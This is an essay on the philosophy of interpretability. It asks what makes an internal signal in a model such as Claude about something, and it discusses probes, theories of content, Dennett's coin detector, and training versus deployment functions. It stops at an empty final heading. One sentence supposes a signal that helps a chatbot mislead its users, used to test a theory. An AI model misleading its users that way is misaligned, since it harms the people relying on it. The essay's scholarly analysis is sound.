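# Whether the internal signals of AI systems have content only within a larger functional pattern

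## What it means for an internal signal to be about something

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI system between its input and its output. Researchers often describe a piece of that activity by what it is about, such as a bridge, a lie or a plan. Philosophers have argued for much longer about similar descriptions of minds and brains. They call the property in question intentionality, which in this sense has nothing to do with acting on purpose. A state is intentional if it has content, meaning that it is about something or that the world has to be a certain way for the state to be accurate.

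A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and some signals inside it rise when a text mentions a particular thing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one such signal for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that the signal responds to Japanese, Chinese and Greek text as well as English. The signal is a number, and a number can vary with something without being about it. For example, the length of the queue at an ice cream van increases with the temperature but isn't about the temperature. So although it is natural to say that the signal is about the bridge, the fact that it rises when a text mentions the bridge isn't enough to show that it is.

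The signal may be about bridges simply because it correlates with them. Or it may have that content only because of its place in a functional pattern, the organised set of causes, effects and uses in which it takes part. If the pattern matters, the relevant part could extend only to the next few layers of the network or include the network's whole training history.

### Activations, probes and interventions

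An activation is the numerical state of some part of a neural network while it processes a particular input. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. If the list has 10,000 entries, one can treat it as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, which researchers call activation space. The bridge signal is usually not a single entry in the list. It is a direction in the space: a fixed set of weights for adding up the entries, such that the total comes out high for texts with bridges in them and low for other texts. When researchers can interpret a pattern like this, they call it a feature. (Templeton and colleagues found theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a very long list.)

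A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's activations. To build one for bridges, a researcher labels texts by whether they mention a bridge, runs them through the network, records the activations at some layer, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers conclude from good performance that the network has learned information relevant to the property. But the score depends on the choice of probe and probing texts as well as on the network.

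Researchers use interventions to study the other direction, from the signal to the output. They change an activation and observe what changes downstream. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge signal, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers separate the content of a state from its vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries the content. A road sign's vehicle is a sheet of painted metal, and its content is that the bridge ahead is closed. In a neural network, the vehicle could be a direction in activation space whose content, if it has any, concerns bridges. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment.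 The distinction matters because a researcher may know exactly which direction is the vehicle and still be unsure whether its content is the Golden Gate Bridge, famous landmarks in general, or just the words "Golden Gate".

Content also makes error possible. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, explain a state's content in terms of the condition that would satisfy it. For example, the belief that Elvis is dead is true if Elvis is dead and false otherwise. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such condition. If someone sees smoke from a smoke machine at a concert and calls the fire brigade, the mistake is in that person's belief that there is a fire, not in the smoke.

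This requirement is hard to meet if a signal's content is whatever reliably raises it. Suppose that the bridge signal also rises for a text about a long pier. On this account, the signal is about bridges or long piers, so it was correct, and any other apparent mistake would widen its content in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) presents the argument with a horse that sets off a dog signal in bad light, and credits it to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. A strict notion of information raises the problem more directly. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were simply carrying information in this sense, no state could misrepresent anything.

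One possible source of a standard of correctness is the rest of the network. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding imagines that the language model BERT, used to sort grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. For that explanation to be true, some activation must misrepresent the noun as a verb. On Harding's account, an activation does this if it causes later layers to process the word as though it were a verb.

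The standard of correctness could also come from the task. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine that neurons in the face area of the human brain respond to an electrical socket just as they do to a face. If correlation alone determines what the neurons represent, they represent faces-or-sockets. But if a scientist assumes that the area's task is to identify other humans, the response to the socket is an error. The weakness is that the scientist chooses the task, and Baker and colleagues accept that another scientist might reasonably choose a different one. In both cases, though, the standard comes from something other than the correlation between signal and input.

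### Two uses of the word "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" usually means any internal encoding of the input. The output of every layer is a representation in this sense, so the claim that layer 20 contains a representation of the text is true by definition. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word more narrowly, for a state that stands for something and helps drive behaviour by standing for it.

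The engineering use is fine. Baker and colleagues point out that it lets people study the mathematical properties of encodings without getting stuck on whether they "really are" representations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, is more wary of it and cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that if every causal step between input and output counts as a representation, the theory that minds work by representing things becomes vacuous.

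An argument goes wrong when it starts with the engineering use of "representation" and ends with the philosophical one. Landau and Keren find this mistake in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from feeding the same inputs to two models and measuring how similar each model's activations are for each pair of inputs. The models are aligned if the pairs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Huh and colleagues found that alignment grows as models get bigger and better, even between models that handle different kinds of data. This is a finding about encodings. They then proposed that the models converge because they are all approximating one underlying reality, and here "representation" has to mean something that can be accurate or inaccurate about the world. Alignment scores cannot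 establish that, because they compare patterns of similarity, and two models could have the same pattern whatever their states were about, or if their states were about nothing.

Landau and Keren seem right about this step, but their objection does not affect the more modest claim that models with similar training data end up with similar statistical structure. In a 2026 follow-up paper, Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental alignment, which can distort the measurement. Many of the reported effects disappeared when they controlled for this.

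Suppose a probe recovers bridge mentions from the representation at some layer, and someone concludes that the network represents bridges. The premise uses "representation" in the engineering sense and may be true. The conclusion needs its own argument because it uses "represents" in the philosophical sense.

### Information and use

Most theories of content draw on two ingredients, which Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls information and use. Information concerns the causes of a signal, so a state represents bridges if it correlates with bridges under the relevant conditions. Use concerns the signal's effects. On this view, a state represents bridges, roughly, if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at them. Probes mainly test for information, while interventions mainly test for use.

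Information has a standard measure. Let X record whether a text mentions a bridge, and R whether the signal is high. The mutual information between them is

I(X, R) = H(X) − H(X | R)

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X | R) is the uncertainty that remains given R. If half of the texts mention a bridge, H(X) is 1 bit. A signal that is high for exactly those texts leaves no uncertainty, so it carries the full bit. A signal unrelated to bridges carries nothing, and one that matches the label nine times out of ten, for both kinds of text, carries about 0.53 bits.

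Yetman, who uses this measure, notes that it is symmetric, so the mention of a bridge carries exactly as much information about the signal as the signal carries about the mention. Aboutness is not symmetric, since nobody thinks that a sentence in a San Francisco guidebook is about an activation in Claude. Information may well be necessary for some kinds of content, but it cannot by itself determine which of two correlated things is about the other.

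A system can also contain information that it doesn't use. Baker and colleagues therefore put a stage called usable information between information and use. The retina's output contains enough information to identify the objects in view, but it needs much more processing before anything could read their identity from it. Later brain areas hold the information in a format that a simple decoder can read, which makes it usable. The brain may still not use it, and experiments have shown that some of the information a decoder can extract from a brain has no effect on behaviour. A successful probe on the bridge signal therefore shows at most that the information is there and easy to read. To show that the system uses the information, one has to find a consumer, a later part of the system that takes the signal as input and acts on it.

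A signal can also have effects without being used in the relevant sense. In Yetman's example, someone who soaks up spilled milk with a street map of Toronto has used the paper, but not as a map. Likewise, if scrambling the bridge signal turns a model's output into gibberish, this shows that the signal matters, but very little about its content. The effect has to fit the supposed content. If raising the signal makes the model write as though a bridge had come up, that is much better evidence that the signal is about bridges.

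Yetman's own account combines the two ingredients. A state represents a feature of the world or of the input if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. The account can therefore support the claim that a bridge signal with the right consumers has content, but not the claim that the same signal without them would have none.

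Philosophers have tried a number of other recipes, which fall into families:

- Informational theories hold that a state is about what it correlates with in its current surroundings.
- Causal theories hold that a state is about whatever normally causes it.
- Function-based theories hold that a state is about what it has the job of tracking, where the job comes from evolution, learning or design.
- Conceptual-role theories hold that a state gets its content from its interactions with other states, for example from the inferences it supports.
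- Structural theories hold that a set of states is about a domain whose internal relations it mirrors, as a subway map mirrors the order of the stations, at least where the system can exploit the likeness.
- Interpretationism holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of it assigns.

Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither the information a signal carries nor the way the system uses it fully explains what the signal is about. Information explains perception well but explains addition or democracy badly, because these don't set off detectors the way edges and cats do. Use works better for abstract subjects but tends to leave several possible contents for the same signal.

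Under all of these theories, a number on its own cannot be about bridges. Even an informational theory requires a link from the inputs to the signal. The theories disagree about how much beyond that link is needed for content.

### Constitutive and evidential claims

"The signal has content only within a larger pattern" can mean two things. The constitutive claim is that without the pattern the signal would have no content, or a different one. Similarly, a banknote is money only because people accept it in payment. The evidential claim is that nobody can know the signal's content without studying the pattern. Similarly, a doctor may need a thermometer to find out whether a patient has a fever, but the patient has the fever whether or not anyone measures it.

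The evidential claim is the easier one to defend. To support their reading of the bridge signal, Templeton and colleagues set out to show both that the concept is reliably present when the signal is active and that changing the signal has relevant effects on behaviour. Testing both is good practice on almost any theory of content. It does not follow that the effects make the signal about the bridge. Someone who thinks that correlation fixes the content can run the same intervention to check that the correlation was not a fluke.

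Experiments will often leave the constitutive claim open. To test it, researchers would hold a signal and its causes fixed, change what the rest of the system does with the signal, and ask whether its content had changed. They can measure the changes in behaviour, but whether these amount to a change in content depends partly on which theory of content they accept.

Morgan and Piccinini draw a similar distinction in discussing interpretationism. Few people would deny the methodological point that ascribing content to the brain's computations has helped scientists to model them. Interpretationists make the much stronger claim that the computations have no content independently of the practice of interpreting them. An argument for the methodological point does not establish the stronger claim.

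### Four scopes

Views also differ in how much of the pattern they bring in, which one can call their scope.

The narrowest scope includes only the signal's consumers, the parts of the system that read it. On this view, the bridge signal is about bridges because its consumers respond in ways appropriate to bridges. This claim is local, so a researcher could hope to check it. One worry is that the term "consumer" may assume what it should explain. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a version of this worry against function-based theories. It argues that when philosophers extend these theories to explain how representation first arises, the idea of organised downstream use already presupposes a system that uses content.

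A wider scope includes the circuit, the connected set of parts that carry out a task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses an algorithm with an intermediate variable that represents whether two of its inputs are the same. The variable's place in the algorithm, together with assumptions about what the inputs and outputs mean, justifies that interpretation. Neuroscience has a good parallel in place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location. In the model that Morgan and Piccinini describe, a bump of activity travels across a sheet of these cells as the animal moves, and the whole sheet works as a map. The scientists who developed the model think it misleading to call a single cell a representation, although each cell contributes to one.

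If the relevant pattern is the whole system, the bridge signal's content would depend on its relations to many other states, such as those for rivers, roads, steel and San Francisco. Holism is the general name for views on which a state or word has its content only through its relations to many others. Interpretationism also belongs here, because on that view an interpreter makes sense of the whole system at once.

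The widest scope adds the system's history and environment. Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers that two people could be alike on the inside and still think about different things, if one lived around water and the other around a different liquid that looked like it. Similarly, suppose a twin of Claude learned from identical text in a world where "Golden Gate Bridge" names a different bridge. The twin's activations would be the same as Claude's, but on Putnam's view its signal would be about the other bridge. Chalmers thinks that states also have a narrow content that depends only on what is inside the system, something like "the large suspension bridge by the city called San Francisco", and that this narrow content will be enough for many purposes in interpretability.

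A separate difficulty is that classical function-based theories make a signal's content depend on its history. If a network's weights matched Claude's by accident, without any training, its signals would have no content on these theories, even if it wrote well about bridges. Landau and Keren describe a less strict view from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which an accidental duplicate has no settled content at first but can acquire it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback.

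Each scope comes in both a constitutive and an evidential version.

| Scope | Constitutive claim: the bridge signal is about bridges only because of... | Evidential claim: nobody can tell what the signal is about without... |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | what the parts that read it do with it | checking what those parts do |
| Circuit | its position in the mechanism that performs the task | tracing that mechanism |
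| Whole system | its relations to the network's many other states | interpreting the network as a whole |
| System with history and environment | the network's training and the actual bridges behind the text | knowing how the network learned, and from what |

A researcher can accept one cell of the table without accepting the rest. Suppose she thinks the consumers make the bridge signal about bridges. She can accept that in practice she will have to trace the circuit to find the consumers, and so hold the evidential claim about circuits without the constitutive one. She can also reject holism outright. If damage to the network destroyed its ability to use French and do arithmetic but left the bridge signal and its consumers intact, she would say the signal was still about bridges. Accepting a wider scope also does not require accepting every narrower one. A philosopher who ties content to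 training might agree with her about the consumers and the lost French, but still hold that the same signal in the accidental duplicate is about nothing.

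## A coin detector whose signal changes content with its job

Nobody will ever meet an accidental duplicate of Claude, so it is hard to have firm views about what its signals would mean. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett raises the same question about history and surroundings with an everyday example, a drinks machine with a device that accepts US quarters. He calls the device a two-bitser, because "two bits" is old slang for a quarter. When someone puts in a quarter, the device enters a certain physical state, and the customer gets a drink.

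This accepting state seems to mean that there is a US quarter in the slot. But the device also enters it for some slugs, which are worthless metal discs of about the right size and weight, and it occasionally rejects a good quarter. Both count as mistakes, although physics explains the response to a slug just as well as the response to a quarter. For Dennett, the device is a quarter detector and not a quarter-or-slug detector only because the people who design, build, own and use it want it to detect quarters.

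Now suppose the device goes to Panama. Standard vending machines can't tell US quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, because American mints struck those coins from the same stock. If the owner of the local Pepsi franchise chooses the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, then on Dennett's view its accepting state is about quarter-balboas from the first coin onwards, even though nothing inside the device has changed. The device will still accept a US quarter, but that is now an error, because the quarter now counts as a slug. It would make no difference if the device's counter still showed the 1,435,792 coins from its years in the US.

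The device might also reach Panama by mistake. Dennett thinks its first acceptance there would mean nothing, but later ones would be about quarter-balboas once somebody noticed that the device was useful and kept it to detect them. This is his least convincing verdict, because one could just as well say that the device is still a quarter detector, though a bad one there, until someone gives it another job.

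| Situation | What the accepting state is about | US quarter accepted | Quarter-balboa accepted | Slug accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the US, detecting quarters | US quarters | correct | error | error |
| In Panama by mistake, before anyone finds a use for it | nothing (according to Dennett) | neither | neither | neither |
| In Panama, chosen for the local coin | quarter-balboas | error | correct | error |

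The device has the same parts, connected the same way, in every row. If the table is right, neither the signal's consumers, nor the circuit, nor the whole device determines what the accepting state is about.

### Why correlation cannot settle the content

Fodor's disjunction problem, which came up earlier with a bridge signal that also rose for a pier, can be quantified with coins. Suppose 1,000 objects go into the machine: 500 quarters, 20 slugs, and 480 other things such as dimes and buttons. The device accepts all the quarters and slugs and nothing else. Its accepting state then carries about 0.88 bits of mutual information about whether the object is a quarter, and almost exactly 1 bit about whether it is a quarter or a slug. If a state were about whatever it matched best, this one would be about quarters-or-slugs, and accepting the slugs would not be a mistake.

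Different numbers would not help, because the full list of things that set off a state will always match it perfectly, and no shorter list can do better. Choosing the most common cause doesn't help either. If slugs outnumbered quarters for a month, the accepting state would be about slugs, and accepting a real quarter would count as an error. The owners would still treat the slugs as the errors and order a better detector.

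*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, applies the problem to interpretability. Suppose an image network has a signal for horses that sometimes also rises for a cow at night. A researcher looking for a signal that is high exactly when there is a horse will miss this one because of its errors. Or she may find it and conclude that it stands for several unrelated things, when the network has mistaken a cow for a horse. More data will only give her a longer list of what sets the signal off.

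Fodor's own solution relies on how the causes depend on each other. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* presents it, a mule painted to look like a zebra can set off someone's concept of a zebra only because zebras do. The link to zebras explains the link to mules, and not the other way round, so the concept is about zebras. This doesn't help much with the coin detector in Panama, which accepts both coins because they have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material. Neither response explains the other. Dennett raises a similar objection about people, asking what shows that someone's concept is *horse* and not *horse or other animal that looks like one*.

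### Content from function

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to use functions to supply what correlation lacks, a standard that a state can fail to meet. Something is wrong with a heart that has stopped beating because it still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a state misrepresents when it has the function of carrying information about something and fails to do so. Function-based theories of content are also called teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that the relevant functions may belong to the systems that produce a representation or to those that use it.

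In the vending machine, people assign the function. Nobody assigned one to the heart, so Millikan appealed to natural selection. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping explains why hearts still exist. Dretske appealed to learning instead. An animal learns to act on an internal state because the state indicates something useful, and this gives the state the function of indicating it. Fodor objected that the learning period has no sharp end, so it is unclear whether a wrong response is an error or just part of what the state is coming to indicate. Dretske's account also rules out innate representations, a consequence he accepted.

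Frogs are the usual test case for how precisely a signal's function determines its content. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Cells in its eye respond to the pellet as they would to a fly, and natural selection favoured those cells because they helped frogs catch flies. Catching flies helped frogs because flies are food, and the cells could detect them because flies are small, dark and moving. So the signal could be about flies, food, or small dark moving things, since all three help explain why frogs have these cells. Responding to the pellet is an error if the signal is about flies or food, but not if it is about small dark moving things. Responding to an edible beetle is an error only if the signal is about flies.

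A theorist can choose between the options by deciding which parts of the frog matter. The parts that use the signal, such as the tongue and the stomach, help the frog only if they get food, while the parts that produce it can respond only to size, darkness and movement. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that the philosopher Karen Neander takes the corresponding state in toads to represent small, dark, moving objects.

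Dennett would not choose, because he thinks that when the evidence supports several accounts of a function equally well, no further fact decides between them, just as none decides what the two-bitser means on its first day in Panama. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) consider such worries about determinacy misguided, because theories of content should be judged as scientific explanations. That may be good enough for biologists, who can explain the snap under any of the three descriptions. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a signal in Claude is about a bridge or only about the words people use for it, which is much the same choice as the one between flies and dark moving spots.

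Dennett's conclusion about frogs and people depends on treating them like the vending machine, which Fodor refused to do. When Dennett first raised the example, Fodor called it irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. An encyclopedia, for instance, is about its subjects only because people write and read it.

Dennett replied with a story in which someone who wants to see the 25th century builds a robot to protect their hibernation capsule until 2401. The robot has to find energy, anticipate dangers, and make alliances with other robots. Dennett argues that if the robot's states have only borrowed content because it exists to serve the sleeper, then ours have only borrowed content too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. The weak point in this argument is that genes don't mean anything, so we can't have borrowed our meanings from them. Someone who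 agrees with Millikan can say that content begins with functions from natural selection.

### Swampman

Making content depend on history also creates a problem. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which Landau and Keren retell, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a human being. Swampman has the original's internal organisation and would talk the same way. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on classical teleosemantics his thoughts, like the signals of Claude's accidental duplicate, are about nothing. Many critics take this as a reason to reject the theory.

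Nicholas Shea holds that a state gets its content from the way it helps a system perform a task, which is why, on his view, a duplicate can acquire content by learning. Roughly, an outcome counts as a task if the system produces it reliably across different inputs and conditions, and if either someone designed the system to produce it or a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised it. The state represents whatever it correlates with or structurally resembles, provided that this relation explains the system's success at the task.

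So if Swampman reaches for a cup, misses, and does better the next time, his states begin to acquire functions. This won't satisfy anyone who is certain that Swampman is thinking about the cup from the start. But the account doesn't require ancestors, which matters for neural networks because they have none.

Another option is to leave history out of the account. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes that a horse signal is mistaken about a cow at night if it leads to bad predictions, such as that a torch will show a horse. This partly resembles Harding's test, which is based on how later layers process the word. It also allows Swampman to make mistakes from the moment he exists. However, a prediction that a horse will appear must itself be about horses, and the proposal still has to explain why it is.

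### Functions from training

According to the research programme *Functions and Representations in AI Systems* at the Pioneer Centre for AI in Denmark, researchers don't agree on how to pinpoint the content of networks' learned representations, partly because it is unclear which theory of content is correct. Among answers that base content on function, the most popular is that training confers the functions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract that opposes this answer, attributes it to the philosopher Patrick Butlin, to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*.

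Coelho Mollo and Millière start from what they call the vector grounding problem. A language model does arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the problem is to explain how those vectors can be about things in the world without depending on people to interpret them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem about symbols in 1990. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each unknown symbol leads only to more unknown symbols.

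Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the informational half of the solution easy. A language model has never encountered a bridge, but it was trained on text by people who had. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, yet they can still think about it. The functional half is harder, because a language model's immediate job is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and only the text determines whether it succeeds.

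Their first argument concerns the fine-tuning that follows this initial training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one, and developers then adjust the model to make such answers more likely. The adjustment favours internal states that help the model get the facts right, so tracking the facts becomes part of those states' function. The model may still get things wrong, because a function sets a standard that the states can fail to meet.

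The second argument is more controversial and is about predicting text alone. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Training therefore favours internal states that track the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this argument to work only in limited domains, and their main example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves.

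*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* compares training with natural selection. Evolution keeps traits that help animals survive, and training keeps weights that reduce the loss, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are. Unlike random mutation, training moves the weights toward lower loss. The paper dismisses this difference because both processes establish a goal and a contrast between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right, but the problem with the frog remains, because a state may reduce the loss by tracking either bridges or the word "bridge".

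Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the states of an untrained duplicate of a language model would not be about anything. They also imagine a model trained only to predict text that, by luck, ends up with the same weights as a fine-tuned model. Any state that gets its content from fine-tuning would lack that content in the model that was never fine-tuned, even though both models would give the same answers.

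The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning could determine whether a language model's states have content, since it isn't what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, and that quite simple animals have states with content. They answer Grindrod's point about performance, but probably won't persuade anyone who thought the twins' states must have the same content.

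### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that networks get their functions the way the two-bitser does. (An etiological function is one that comes from a thing's causal history.) A system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only involved predicting text.

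The philosopher Clint Hurshman objects that engineers don't know what the parts of a neural network do, so they can't intend the parts to do it. Under the proposal, however, a part has a function if it contributes to the function of the whole, whether or not anyone knows how. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and on this account that was enough to give the minerals the function of forming them. Likewise, an activation has the function of carrying information about something if that is how it helps the system do what people use it for, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

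Suppose that a language model has a signal that is high when a text mentions an animal that writers usually describe as deadly. Training kept the signal because it helped the model predict what came next in encyclopedias, news reports and horror stories. A pet shop then uses the model, without any further training, to tell customers which animals could kill them. This mostly works because writers are right about most animals, including cobras and hamsters. But fiction often portrays tarantulas as deadly, when their bite is usually about as bad as a bee sting. The signal is therefore high for tarantulas, and the model warns a customer that the shop's tarantula could kill her.

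On the training view, the signal is about what writers call deadly, so it was right about the tarantula, and the shop relied on it for something outside its job. On the deployment view, the signal is about which animals can kill people, so it was wrong. If the customer misspells "tarantula" and this keeps the signal low, the signal is wrong on the training view and right on the deployment view.

| Customer's word | Signal | Content from training: "writers call this animal deadly" | Content from deployment: "this animal can kill a person" |
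|---|---|---|---|
| cobra | high | correct | correct |
| tarantula | high | correct | error |
| tarantulla | low | error | correct |

The two views also disagree about what would change the content. If the shop's owner gives her brother a copy of the model for writing horror stories, the deployment view implies that the signal in his copy is about reputations again, though the weights are the same, while the training view implies that its content hasn't changed. But if the shop fine-tunes the model on accurate answers about animals, the training view also allows the signal to become about real danger, and the two views mostly agree.

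The main argument for deployment functions is that interpretability researchers usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people now use it for. The shop would certainly call the tarantula answer a mistake. But the content from training is more useful to someone trying to predict the next mistake, because it gives them a reason to check other animals whose bites are less harmful than their reputations suggest.

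Deployment functions are worse at explaining the content of signals that work against a system's users. A signal that helps a chatbot mislead its users contributes nothing to the purpose for which they use the chatbot, so it is hard to see how the signal could get its content from that purpose. On the training view, the signal can still have content, provided that training kept it because of what it tracked.

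## A chess program said to want its queen out early

The training and deployment views both start with a signal and try to explain what gives it its content. Dennett's essay *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977) contains an example with no such signal. The designer of a chess program, criticising a rival program, told Dennett, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the rival's queen around the board. But in a passage that Cummins (1986) quotes at the start of *Inexplicit Information*, Dennett adds that none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

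If the designer was right, the belief belongs to the whole program, not to any single part of it. Someone could print out the program's memory after every move and never find the belief, although anyone who played a few games against the program would notice it. One can predict what the program will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires and assuming it will do whatever makes sense given them. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

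### How the queen comes out

Cummins asks what could be going on inside such a program. It might have a general rule for bringing out its highest-rated piece, and so construct the goal of moving the queen in most of its games. In that case, the program would have a state with the right content. Cummins sets this possibility aside and describes three programs that never construct the goal.

One such program brings its queen out early because of the order in which it considers moves. It starts with its least valuable pieces and considers the queen only when no other move scores well, which would normally delay the queen's first move. But its designers wrote the scoring for the later stages of the game, so it gives high scores to aggressive moves, and few opening moves are aggressive. The program therefore turns to the queen much too soon.

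In another case, the opponent is partly responsible. The program fights for the centre of the board with weak tactics, and good opponents respond in ways that leave only the queen to protect its knights. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that consist of two lefts, a right, and a blue station wagon to look out for. The directions work only because of how the streets run and where a neighbour parks, so the information about where he lives is partly in the neighbourhood. Similarly, the goal of bringing out the queen is really the opponent's.

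The third program contains an instruction to bring the queen out early. Cummins thinks the program merely executes this instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program doesn't represent the instruction to itself, so it can't use it as a premise in its reasoning or give it up when the evidence goes against it. Cummins takes belief to require both abilities, so he denies that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, however well that description predicts its play.

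Cummins and Dennett agree that the description is useful and that no state in the program has the description's content, but they disagree about whether this kind of usefulness is enough for belief. The differences that Cummins draws matter in practice because the three programs need different repairs. An engineer would have to change the scoring in the first, the tactics in the second and one line of code in the third, and knowing that the program "thinks it should get its queen out early" won't help her choose among these repairs.

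### Two black boxes

The engineer's point of view also misses some things. Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, illustrates this with a fable that he later included in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. A wire connects two boxes. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing the first button makes the red light flash, and pressing the second makes the green light flash. Each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits down the wire.

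Scientists open box B and find a supercomputer. They can trace, step by step, how any particular string leads to its light. But they can't find anything the red strings have in common, and they can't predict the light for a new string without working through everything the computer would do with it. When they alter a string from box A, even by one bit, the amber light almost always comes on.

Al and Bo, the two hackers who built the boxes, eventually explain how they work. Each box contains a large database of facts about the world and a program that draws conclusions from them. The first button makes box A pick a statement that is true according to its database and send it in English, using a standard code for text. The second makes it send a falsehood. Box B translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own database. The red light means true, the green light means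 false, and the amber light means that the string isn't a proper English sentence. Once the scientists know this, they can make as many strings that turn on the red light as they like, such as the code for "Whales don't fly".

Some philosophers in the fable object that the red strings aren't exactly the true sentences of English, because the databases contain mistakes and some truths are too long to send. Al and Bo reply that nobody has a better description. Dennett accepts that a purely formal description of the red strings must exist, because the boxes are ordinary computers, but he expects it to be hopelessly unwieldy.

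The fable makes a good case that someone who knows only the wiring misses something important. It is a much weaker case for content that belongs only to wholes. Each box has a database, and it is natural to say that one entry is about whales and another about New York. The scientists missed these contents because they didn't know the code. With the chess program, they could decode everything and still not find the belief about the queen.

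### When a pattern is real

Perhaps the belief about the queen is a convenient fiction. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes a test for telling real patterns from merely apparent ones, using pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Describing the bars takes far fewer bits than the 900 needed to send the picture dot by dot.

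Now suppose that noise flips some of the dots at random. An exact description has to include the exceptions as well as the bars. If p is the proportion of flipped dots, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

This comes to about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 bits if 25% are wrong. At 50% it is the full 900 bits, so mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if no one has found that shorter description. The bars are real by this test at 25% noise but not at 50%.

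Dennett extends his argument from patterns of dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a similar machine that could also reproduce itself would need 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen about 3 km across. An observer could predict what the cells will do by applying the rule to all of them hundreds of thousands of times, or she could work out White's best move. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly, but it saves so much work that Dennett counts the pattern it relies on as real.

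Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody expects to find by cutting an object open. Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains a matching pattern of structures. Dennett replies that a rule can govern what a system does without being written down inside it, just as the principles of aerodynamics govern the shape of a bird's wing.

Dennett counts a difference that reliably changes what happens next as a cause, so for him a pattern like this can be a cause even though cells or neurons carry out every physical step. His example is a restaurant with a sign in its window that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and knowing whether people understand it is much more useful for predicting the crowd's size than knowing its colour or typeface.

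A drawback of the test, which Dennett accepts, is that two conflicting interpretations can both pass it. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Sometimes Brown predicts that she will order the steak when Jones predicts the lobster, and each treats his own failures as noise. If both do well in the long run, Dennett says there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. The same could happen with a chess program. If one observer holds that it wants its queen out, and another that it worries about its knights and uses the queen to protect them, both could win money betting on its moves.

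### Interpreting Karl from scratch

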